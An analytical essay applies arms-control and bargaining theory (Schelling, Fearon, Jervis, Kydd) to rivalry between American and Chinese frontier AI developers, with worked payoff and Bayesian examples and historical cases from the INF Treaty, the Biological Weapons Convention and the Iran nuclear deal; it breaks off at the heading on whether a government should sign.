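# Credible commitments and arms control between AI developers whose rivals declare hostile aims

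## What makes a commitment credible between rivals

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because whoever made it will have a reason to carry it out when the time comes, or will have no choice. Arms control depends on such commitments between rivals, who agree to limit certain weapons or capabilities while still competing with, and even threatening, each other in most other ways. Strategists developed much of the theory during the Cold War with nuclear weapons in mind. It is now relevant to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, and to the governments that back them.

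Two such companies, one American and one Chinese, might each have the chips and staff ready for a training run that its own safety researchers think could produce a model nobody can control. Each would rather delay the run for a year, until better tests exist. But neither wants to delay alone, because by then the other may have the model, the customers and perhaps a military advantage for its government. So both start the run and take a risk that each wanted to avoid.

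Two adversaries may both gain from a deal, but neither can tell whether the other will keep its word. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this the assurance dilemma and quotes the American vice president, JD Vance, as an example. When an interviewer asked him whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable, he answered that he did not know, because China might not pause as well.

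### Companies train the models, but only states can sign treaties

If both companies were in the same country, the legislature could order both to delay, and a court could punish the one that did not. Even a private contract between them would make their promises somewhat credible. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued. This right lets a company make promises that others can rely on. Without it, the company could not borrow money or sign a contract, because its partners would have no remedy if it cheated.

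An American and a Chinese company have no common court that could reliably stop a training run. Only their governments can sign a treaty and then bind the companies by law at home. A limit on training therefore depends on both the promise between the states and each state's control over its own developers. Schelling noted that a threat cannot deter an adversary who is too weak to control the people he represents. Such an adversary cannot make credible promises either. A government cannot honestly guarantee its laboratories' restraint if it does not know what they are doing, and a company that means to hold back cannot guarantee that its government will not order it to go ahead.

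### Threats, promises and arms control

Schelling argued that people often have to give up some freedom deliberately to make a promise or threat believable. He imagined a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house, but the seller knows it is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can believe him when he refuses to go higher. The commitment fails if the seller can pay the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet.

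Unlike the buyer's bet, which works against the seller, a promise benefits the other party. Schelling writes that two parties need a promise "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat", as an agreement to delay a training run does.

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to make it fail or to punish it. In deterrence by denial, the threat is failure. For example, a government that can cut off a rival's supply of advanced chips within days may convince the rival that a forbidden training run would never finish. In deterrence by punishment, the rival can finish the run but is threatened with harm afterwards, such as trade sanctions. Punishment is usually the harder threat to believe, because carrying it out after the forbidden act hurts both sides and no longer prevents anything. The rival will therefore look for any loophole that would excuse the government from carrying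 out its threat.

A threat also has to come with a credible assurance that the rival will not be harmed if it holds back. Schelling observed that a threat of massive destruction may deter only if it carries an implicit promise to spare an enemy who complies. A government that expects sanctions whether or not its companies keep to a limit has little reason to enforce it.

Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin applied this to weapons in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They described arms control as an enlargement of military strategy, in a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They argued that potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. On this view, a government can negotiate limits with a country it regards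 as hostile, even if neither side's attitude changes, because it seeks limits for the same reason it buys weapons, which is to be safer.

Arms control does not have to mean fewer arms. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in *Operations Research*, cautions that by some measures the level of armament may not fall at all. Henry Kissinger, then an academic strategist, wanted both sides to keep retaliatory forces that no first strike could destroy, because these would make an attacker less sure of success. Donald Brennan, who edited a 1961 collection of essays on arms control, proposed that controls should remove more danger than they introduce, which is probably the most useful test for an AI agreement. A limit on training runs introduces the danger that a party which obeys it will fall behind one that secretly does not.

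### Two games that look alike

Better information would be enough to stop the two companies only if each would delay once it knew for certain that the other would. Game theorists use one simple model for that case and another for the case where each company would go ahead anyway. The numbers below are illustrative and measure how much one company values each outcome, on a scale where 100 is everything at stake between the two.

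| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both delay | 50 | 50 |
| This company trains, the other delays | 70 | 40 |
| Both train | 30 | 30 |
| This company delays, the other trains | 10 | 10 |

The columns differ only in the value of training alone. That value is 70 for a company or state that wants to be ahead more than it wants to be safe. The most extreme case is the maximalist, a party that wants lasting dominance over its rivals and would break any agreement to get it. The value is 40 for a security seeker, a party that races mainly out of fear and would keep an agreement that made it safe. A security seeker would rather both sides hold back than be the only owner of a dangerous model and face a frightened rival.

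If the rival delays with probability p, then in the prisoner's dilemma delaying is worth 50p + 10(1 − p) to the company and training is worth 70p + 30(1 − p). Training is worth 20 more whatever p is, so even perfect knowledge of the rival's plans would not change the company's choice. If the rival were certain to delay, the company would still get 70 from training and only 50 from delaying.

In the assurance game, training is worth only 40p + 30(1 − p), and delaying is better when p is above two thirds. Information about the rival can therefore change a company's choice. A company that thinks its rival has an even chance of delaying will train, since training is then worth 35 and delaying 30. If inspections or frank talks raise that chance to three quarters, the company will delay, since delaying is then worth 40 and training 37.5. Verification, which means checking that the other party keeps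 the agreement, may be all that such a pair needs.

In a prisoner's dilemma, verification has to do more than show each party what the other is doing. Something, such as a reliable penalty, must cut the value of training alone by more than 20 points, from 70 to below the 50 for mutual restraint. The payoffs then have the order of an assurance game, and information about the other party can again affect what each chooses.

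In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) thought it far-fetched that two states in a pure assurance game, or stag hunt, would fail to cooperate, since they need only talk. That seems right if each knows whether the other is a security seeker or a maximalist. Usually neither knows, and a maximalist has every reason to describe itself as a security seeker. Fearon treats this kind of problem as a separate cause of conflict, in which leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve and gain by misrepresenting it. Because words alone are then weak evidence of intentions, strategists look for costly signals, which are acts with drawbacks that would deter a party with other intentions.

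Learning a rival's true aims can also bring war closer by ending the hope of a bargain. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the example of Britain and France in the 1930s, which made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the British grew more confident that he wanted more than they were willing to give. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east.

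Repetition is the usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. If the parties expect to meet again, each can punish the other's cheating later, and the value of future cooperation may outweigh the gain from cheating once. Schelling suggested creating this repetition by dividing a bargain into small steps. For example, if two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, they can take turns making small payments, so that neither risks more than one payment.

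The threat of future retaliation cannot hold rivals to an agreement if a single betrayal can be final. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to an open gunfight. With no sheriff to protect them, neither can trust a truce, however long they expect to be neighbours, because the one who is betrayed will be dead and unable to retaliate. Much of the disagreement about AI agreements is about whether a developer that lost one round of the race could still recover and retaliate.

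### Why a sincere promise can be worthless

Two parties may be unable to make a deal even if they know each other's motives perfectly. In what Fearon calls a commitment problem, both would prefer a bargain to fighting but cannot reach one because at least one of them would have an incentive to break it. The most important case is when the balance of power is shifting.

Suppose a leading AI power and its rival have to divide something worth 100. If the rival forces a confrontation now, by sabotage, blockade or war, it expects to get 40 and the leader expects to get 50. The remaining 10 would be destroyed. Any peaceful division that gives the rival between 40 and 50 would therefore suit both better than a confrontation. Next year, however, the leader's advantage in AI will have grown so much that the rival will expect only 20 from a confrontation.

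The leader therefore promises the rival 40 next year if the rival does not fight now. But by then, fighting will be worth 20 to the rival, so the leader will have no reason to offer more than 21. The rival can foresee this. Unless something binds the leader to its promise, the promise is worth about 20, and the rival does better to fight now.

Powell's general condition, simplified here to a single division that takes place next year, is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting today. Suppose the leader could expect 70 from a fight by next year, with 10 again destroyed. Nobody would believe a promise that left it with less than 70, so it can credibly offer at most 30, and the rival needs 40. The leader's prospects improve by 20 (from 50 to 70), while avoiding a fight today saves only 10. Had the shift been slower, so that the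 leader could expect only 55 by next year, it could credibly have offered up to 45, and a deal would at least have been possible.

The problem in this example doesn't require hostile aims, and no one is lying. The leader may fully intend to pay when it makes the offer. Fearon stresses that the mistrust comes from the opportunities one side will have later, and would remain even if each side could read the other's mind. A government or company that publicly declares hostile aims gives its rivals a second reason for mistrust, but dropping those aims would not remove the first.

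Fearon's historical case is Russia before 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but once it was stronger, Austria would have had to give way and Russia would have been tempted to press its advantage. Fearon thinks this made Berlin more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it alone caused the First World War. That seems a fair estimate of the effect a commitment problem usually has.

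The same problem arises when what is being negotiated is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns believed he would use them to demand more, and a destructive war followed. Advanced chips and access to the strongest models could be similar to the islands, because conceding them to calm a rival may also strengthen its position in the next round of negotiations.

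The side that is gaining power can address the commitment problem by making concessions in advance or by limiting its own new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it. Both remedies require something that one side can visibly hand over or give up.

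### Why AI makes the problem sharper

One way AI strains these remedies is through speed. If a model can help build its successor, a small lead might become a large one within months, and in Powell's account large, rapid shifts in power break bargains. Some writers expect the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so, though others doubt that any lead would last that long. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of commitment problems. That claim depends on what governments believe, since a rival that expects to be helpless next year has the gunslinger's reasons to act now, even if its fears are exaggerated.

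AI work is also easier to hide than nuclear work. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but computation leaves no physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out, so an inspector in a data centre will have trouble telling a permitted use of the chips from a forbidden one. Nuclear inspectors can also plan their visits around breakout time, the time a violator needs from starting to cheat to having the forbidden capability. Nobody can estimate breakout time for AI with much confidence, because researchers do not understand well how a model's abilities depend on its training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse believe that monitoring devices inside the chips could make up for much of these difficulties, if engineers can build them at scale.

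A trained model is a set of computer files, so a developer that deletes it in front of inspectors may still have a copy elsewhere. By contrast, a state that scraps a missile in front of witnesses no longer has that missile. A leading developer that wants to reassure its rival by giving up some of its strength can let inspectors watch it dismantle a data centre, but it has no equally convincing way to show that it has given up the model or what its engineers learned while training it.

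## Judging what a rival's declared aims reveal

Officials judging whether a rival would keep a limit on AI development usually begin with the rival's declared aims, meaning what its government or companies publicly say they want to achieve. The American and Chinese governments have both put theirs in writing. Some of the language is what a maximalist would write, but a frightened government could have written most of it too.

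### What the governments and companies say they want

The Trump administration set out its aims in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). In the introduction, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race. In a quotation on the opening page, President Trump called holding "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

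The three officials' reasons are milder than the slogan. They expected whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Dominance in that sense means most of the world builds on American chips and models, which a rival might dislike but could tolerate. The administration also wanted to tighten controls on chip exports, build high-security data centres for the military and the intelligence services, and collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects. A Chinese planner who reads this can't tell whether the Americans mainly want to win customers or want something closer to control.

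Trump's later statements leave the same doubt. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that whoever wins AI "wins", claimed a large lead over China and rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control the technology, according to Republic World's *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'*. He used the same line in December at the site of a new chip factory in Arizona, in a speech transcribed in RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026). But earlier in September he had played down the need for checks on AI for a defensive reason that a security seeker could also have given. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he said he was worried about ceding America's edge over China.

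China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan. The State Council wanted a "first-mover advantage" and planned for military and civilian researchers to share their results. It also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and cited the country's more complex security situation as a reason to hurry.

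China has not publicly dropped the 2030 goal, but its leaders now speak more gently. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a 13-point plan for the global governance of AI, summarised in ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). The plan names no other country, as Just Security noted, and it calls for a framework anchored in the United Nations and for respect for national sovereignty, according to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as reported in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). These statements may be sincere, but a country in second place would also say such things if it wanted the leader to share or slow down.

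The companies are more open about what they are building. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that several American developers explicitly aim for systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was beginning to aim for superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, told a conference in China in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries.

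None of these men says he wants his company to rule a foreign country. But when a chief executive promises his investors superintelligence, officers in another country may believe they are hearing his government's aims. According to a study that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating a private firm's capabilities as an extension of the American state's.

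### When hostile words mean little and when they mean a lot

Leaders often talk this way for audiences at home. In Arizona, Trump was speaking to the managers and builders of a chip factory, who would gain from a race. Company heads describe their aims to investors whose money they need and engineers they hope to hire. A president who wanted only to be safe from China would probably still promise to win, because voters and legislators are more willing to pay for that than for a draw.

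Negotiators also exaggerate, because a party that seems determined to win can demand more in return for stopping. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reported that Trump warned at the United Nations that he could annihilate Iran if there was no peace deal and, in the same speech, predicted a deal after the November elections. The newspaper's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an American audience in November to have no illusions about the differences between the United States and China over AI, but also said that the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models. Talk of supremacy did not prevent the 2026 summits, whatever they achieve.

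Hostile words are much stronger evidence when doctrine, budgets and deployments match them. A government writes military doctrine to instruct its own officers, so it can't easily mislead a rival there without misleading its own army. Budgets are evidence because the money could have gone elsewhere. When Hitler wrote in the 1920s that Germany needed land in the east, a reader could have dismissed it as the boast of a failed politician. That was no longer reasonable by 1938, when the military's share of German national output had risen from under 1% to almost 20% since he took power, according to the historian Adam Tooze.

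American conduct on AI has been less consistent than that. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. A leader who wanted lasting dominance above all else would be very unlikely to do that. But in November 2026 Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). An analyst in Beijing could therefore find evidence for either view of American aims, depending on which year they looked at.

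Even consistent conduct would be hard to interpret. Tank divisions near a border are useful mainly for attack or defence, and their position and supplies often show which is intended. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), point out that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A maximalist, a security seeker and a company that only wanted to sell chatbots would all build large data centres.

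### Jervis's two models

Officials have to decide how to deal with a rival even when they can't tell what it wants. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described the two main views of how to treat such a rival, which he called the deterrence model and the spiral model.

In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor looking for weakness. It takes whatever it can get at low risk, and it learns from each concession that threats work, so it demands more the next time. A government facing such a rival should arm, make its threats clear and stand firm even over matters of little value, because its conduct there affects what the rival expects elsewhere. People who hold this view usually cite the British and French concessions to Hitler, above all the Munich agreement of 1938.

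In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but each protects itself in ways that make the other less safe. Jervis thought that psychology makes this worse. A government knows that its own weapons are for defence and assumes that its rival knows this too. When the rival arms in response, the government thinks the rival has nothing to fear and concludes that it must be planning an attack. The government then buys more weapons, and the rival draws the same conclusion about it. The usual example is Europe before 1914. If this model is right, firmness helps cause the war it was meant to prevent, and an early concession might have avoided it.

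Each model describes the mistake that officials risk making if they follow the other. Conciliating an aggressor gives away strength and encourages it, while threatening a frightened rival creates the enemy that officials were afraid of. Jervis concluded that supporters of the two models disagree less about how states behave in general than about what a particular rival wants. People who urged conciliation towards the Soviet Union in the 1960s did not necessarily think that Britain should have conciliated Hitler.

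American controls on chip exports illustrate the difficulty. If the deterrence model fits China, the controls keep a valuable resource from an aggressor. If the spiral model fits, they help persuade Beijing that the Americans mean to keep China weak permanently. China then spends more on its own chips and has less reason to accept any limit. The Chinese response would look much the same in either case, which makes it hard to tell whether the policy is prudent or harmful.

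Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, tried to avoid this choice in a memorandum of January 1907. He wrote that Germany might be consciously seeking to dominate Europe or might have no clear plan at all, and that Britain did not need to decide which, because German power would be dangerous either way. His advice assumes that British policy would not affect German aims. In the spiral model, following it could lead a Germany with no clear plan to seek dominance.

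Karl Mueller stresses in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a rival acts on what its leaders believe about AI. Patell and Guest separate three of those beliefs: that AI can give someone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. A rival is likely to consider a preventive attack only if it gives some credence to all three. Declared aims bear mostly on the third, so gentler language would do little to calm a rival worried about raw capability, though hostile language can make that worry more urgent.

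### Kydd on when mistrust is justified

Jervis explained spirals largely by errors of judgement. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd showed that spirals can happen without such errors. He defined trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In the two games described earlier, this means one state trusts another if it thinks the other is probably playing the assurance game and not the prisoner's dilemma. Each state needs a minimum level of trust before it will risk cooperating, as the company in the assurance game did.

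Suppose two security seekers are both below that level. Each arms, as a maximalist would in its place. Each then sees the other arm and reasonably becomes a little more suspicious. Neither has made a mistake, since arming is evidence of maximalist aims, but each now has a less accurate belief about the other.

Kydd did not think this happens in most cases. Security seekers behave differently from maximalists on average, so governments that weigh evidence properly should move towards the truth more often than away from it. A long and bitter rivalry is therefore some evidence that at least one side cannot be trusted. This conflicts with the assumption that hostility is usually a misunderstanding, and it is probably Kydd's most important disagreement with the spiral model.

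Judging a rival's aims depends on governments weighing the evidence properly, and Jervis collected many examples of leaders who fitted new facts to what they already believed. When the Soviet Union cut its army by over a million men in the 1950s, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, attributed the cuts to economic weakness. If the Soviets had enlarged the army, he would presumably have called that hostile. Someone who explains both a rival's threats and its concessions as signs of bad faith has stopped learning from its conduct.

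Kydd's remedy is a costly signal, a concession large enough that a maximalist would refuse to make it but small enough that a security seeker can risk making it before knowing whether the other side will respond. Either type can give a speech about peace without risk, and complete disarmament would be too dangerous for both.

### How far words and acts should move an estimate

An analyst can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much a hostile speech should count. Suppose, for illustration, that she starts with a 30% chance that the rival is a maximalist and a 70% chance that it is a security seeker. She also believes that 90% of maximalists would talk of dominance, but that 60% of security seekers would too, for the reasons of domestic politics and bargaining given above.

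In a hypothetical group of 1,000 rivals, 300 are maximalists and 700 are security seekers. If 270 of the maximalists and 420 of the security seekers talk of dominance, 690 rivals do so in all. The chance that a rival who talks this way is a maximalist is therefore 270 out of 690, or 39%, which is only nine percentage points above the analyst's initial estimate of 30%.

She then asks the rival to accept intrusive inspection, with foreign inspectors in its data centres, and it agrees. She thinks 20% of maximalists and 80% of security seekers would agree. Among those who talked of dominance, that means 54 of the 270 maximalists and 336 of the 420 security seekers. The chance that the rival is a maximalist falls to 54 out of 390, or 14%, less than half of what it was before anybody spoke.

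| What the analyst observes | Maximalists (of 300) | Security seekers (of 700) | Chance of a maximalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks of dominance | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| Talks of dominance, then accepts inspection | 54 | 336 | 14% |
| Talks of dominance, then refuses inspection | 216 | 84 | 72% |
| Does not talk of dominance | 30 | 280 | 10% |

A rival's response to inspection is stronger evidence than its language because the two types differ more in how they respond. A security seeker is four times as likely as a maximalist to accept inspection, while a maximalist is only one and a half times as likely as a security seeker to talk of dominance. If hostile language became so common that 85% of security seekers used it, hearing it would raise the estimated probability that the rival is a maximalist only from 30% to 31%. Whether a 14% chance of facing a maximalist is low enough for an agreement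 depends on the payoffs.

The percentages in the table describe a rival that has little reason to hide its ambitions, so the last line, which seems to support taking China's gentler statements at face value, should be treated with care. If instead 60% of maximalists that were behind in the race avoided talk of dominance, compared with 40% of security seekers, gentle statements would raise the estimated probability that the rival is a maximalist to 39%.

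Refusing inspections can also mislead rivals. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in Iraq for years, and many governments concluded that he was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had destroyed nearly all of them in 1991. Saddam told his FBI interrogator that he had feared showing Iran how weak he was. Those who refuse inspections may therefore be hiding something other than what the inspectors are looking for, and AI companies have many secrets they would want to keep from a foreign rival.

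The 20% figure for acceptance is also uncertain, because a patient maximalist might accept inspection for years while waiting for a better moment. If 60% of maximalists would do this, acceptance would lower the estimate only to 33%.

The rival's aims may also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Most models of costly signals assume that a state's aims stay fixed, but governments replace their leaders, and leaders change their minds, perhaps especially when overwhelming power comes within reach. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a security seeker turns into a maximalist, and no chance of the reverse. An estimated 14% chance that the rival is a maximalist would then rise to 22% after one year, even if the rival did nothing suspicious. Because evidence about a rival's aims goes out of date, an agreement has to keep producing more of it.

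### The Soviet Union and the INF Treaty

In the early 1980s, neither superpower sounded like a partner for disarmament. Soviet doctrine still predicted the worldwide victory of socialism, and Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. The Soviets had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three nuclear warheads and could reach all of western Europe. When NATO began to station American missiles there in response, Soviet negotiators walked out of arms control talks.

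Four years later, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all their ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline, the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846. Each side could at first make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year, and for 13 years each kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories.

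These acts required sacrifices that a Soviet government planning to conquer western Europe would have been unlikely to make. Kydd treats the treaty as one of a series of signals by which Gorbachev earned Western trust, along with the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the cut of 500,000 troops he announced in 1988. Analysts who relied on Soviet ideology to judge what Gorbachev was willing to do, or on Reagan's speeches to judge what Reagan was willing to do, would have been wrong.

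The negotiations also showed why a sincere party may resist inspection. American officials had demanded the right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere, at any time, and probably expected a refusal. When the Soviets seemed ready to agree in 1987, the Americans withdrew the demand because their intelligence agencies and arms companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty lasted three decades, but its inspections ended in 2001. In a speech in Munich in 2007, Vladimir Putin complained that other countries were acquiring missiles that Russia had given up, and said Russia had to think about its own security. The United States later concluded that Russia had begun testing a forbidden cruise missile by 2008. It made the accusation publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. Russia denied the charge, said its missile could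 fly only 480 kilometres, and accused the Americans of breaches of their own. Putin's complaint turned out to be a useful warning. He had named a particular treaty and given a reason for wanting to be free of it, which was more informative than general hostility would have been.

### The secret programme under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union's conduct on biological weapons contradicted its declared aims. It helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972 and, with the United States and Britain, became one of the three governments that kept the official copies. Members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that had no peaceful justification, and to destroy any weapons they had within nine months of the convention's entry into force in 1975.

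The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted this partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. Richard Nixon had already given up America's in 1969.

Around the time the convention came into force, the Soviets were greatly expanding their programme. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company. The programme employed some 60,000 people at its height, according to Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, who moved to the United States in 1992. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove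 it. The outside world learned little about the programme's scale until another senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it, but the US State Department has judged in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme.

Other governments could learn almost nothing about Soviet aims from the Soviet signature on the convention, because a state with maximalist aims and a state seeking security would both have signed a treaty that nobody could check.

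It is not clear that the Soviet leaders were maximalists all along. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans also had a secret programme. If many of their superiors thought the same, fear drove at least part of the cheating, as it would in a spiral. Inspections might have reassured the Soviets as well as exposing their cheating.

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme continued under Gorbachev, while his government was destroying missiles in front of American inspectors. The same leadership was breaking one arms control agreement while keeping another. The missile agreement's better inspections were probably a large part of the reason, though biological work is also easier to hide and Gorbachev may not have had full control of the people who did it. An analyst would therefore do better to estimate the chance that a rival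 will keep a particular agreement than to ask whether it is trustworthy in general. Trained AI models are easy to copy, so hiding them would be more like hiding anthrax cultures than hiding missiles.

### Iran and the United States under the nuclear deal

Iran declared extremely hostile aims. Crowds at official events chanted "Death to America", and the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said in September 2015 that Israel would not exist in 25 years. He also said that Islam forbade nuclear weapons, but few Western governments gave that statement much weight because Iran had built two enrichment plants in secret.

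Iran had nevertheless signed a nuclear agreement that July with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to roughly 6,100. It also agreed to reduce its stockpile of enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to no more than 300, and to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% suited to a weapon. American officials estimated that this lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. Most of the limits were to expire after 10 or 15 years.

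Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. In 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, and it corrected this each time. The Trump administration certified to Congress in 2017 that Iran was complying, but in May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and brought back the sanctions.

In this case, the hostile statements that proved accurate came from the American side. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators published a letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the agreement "with the stroke of a pen". As a candidate, Trump called it disastrous and promised to dismantle it. Both statements concerned a specific act that a president could carry out alone and with little immediate downside. They were far better evidence than "Death to America", which committed nobody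 to any specific action. The deal is also a clear example of a type shift, since one American government signed it and the next left it while Iran was still complying.

Iran waited about a year, then gradually began to exceed the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Israel attacked Iran that month, and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites. By September 2026 a new American war against Iran was nearing its seventh month, and Trump was still citing the nuclear threat to justify it, PBS News' *WATCH LIVE* (2026) reported. In November regional governments were trying to prevent a return to all-out war, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

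Critics of the deal can still argue that Iran was a patient maximalist that would have kept to the limits until they expired and then built a bomb. Its compliance between 2016 and 2019 doesn't rule this out, because a security seeker would have behaved the same way in those years. Defenders reply that the deal kept Iran a year from a bomb while it lasted, whatever Iran wanted. The defenders seem to have the stronger argument, given what followed, though nobody can know what Iran would have done in the 2030s.

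### How much three cases can support

Soviet and Iranian conduct under inspection is very little evidence that a hostile rival keeps its word as long as inspectors are present and the other side keeps its own. By the usual statistical standard, two successes in two attempts are compatible with any underlying success rate from about 16% to 100%. Even that range assumes the two cases are a random sample, but historians studied them because they were important and because the evidence eventually came out. If a state has broken an arms agreement and never been caught, its case is either missing from the record or counted as a success.

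The three cases can't supply the percentages in the worked example either. Estimating how many maximalists accept inspection requires knowing which governments were maximalists, and historians often infer this from whether the government cheated, which would make the estimate circular. Two of the cases concern the same state. All three involve weapons whose effects both sides understood when they signed, whereas the American and Chinese governments do not yet agree on what the most advanced AI systems will be able to do.

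## Testing whether any agreement can hold

After estimating the chance that its rival is a maximalist, a government has to decide whether that chance is low enough to justify signing. The decision depends on how much the rival could gain by cheating, how much the government would lose, and how likely inspectors are to notice in time. The government can first work out whether a calculating rival would keep the agreement, and then whether to sign given the chance that the rival is a maximalist, which would break it. The numbers below are illustrative, and their scale differs from that of the earlier payoff tables because they count value over many periods instead of a single decision.

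Suppose each side gets 3 points in every period when both hold back and 1 point in every period when both race. Each side values the future slightly less than the present, with a discount factor of 0.9, so a point in the next period is worth 0.9 points today and a point in the period after that is worth 0.81. Permanent restraint is then worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + ... = 30 points to each side, and permanent racing is worth 10.

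### Would the rival comply?

A rival that keeps the agreement gets 30. If it cheats, there is a probability d of timely detection, meaning that the other side discovers the violation early enough to respond before the violator gains from it. Both sides then go back to racing, which is worth 10. If detection fails or comes too late, the cheat wins a prize, W. Cheating is therefore worth 10d + W(1 − d) on average, and the rival does better to comply when

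d ≥ (W − 30) / (W − 10).

For a prize of 50, a 50% chance of timely detection is enough to make the rival comply. A prize of 100 requires 78%, and a prize of 1,000 requires 98%. If the prize is below 30, the rival complies even without inspectors. This is true of a security seeker, which values winning alone less than mutual restraint.

By the same formula, the agreement can hold only if the chance of missing a violation is at most 20 / (W − 10). Making the prize ten times as large cuts this limit to about a tenth of its value.

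This step depends on the rival's own estimates of d and W. If the inspectors are better than the rival thinks, they will catch more cheating than it expects, but they will deter less than they would if it knew how good they were. A less patient rival is also harder to deter. With a discount factor of 0.8, restraint is worth only 15 and racing 5, so for a prize of 100 the required chance of detection rises from 78% to 89%. A rival that expects the agreement to collapse soon would reason in much the same way.

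### Should a government sign?

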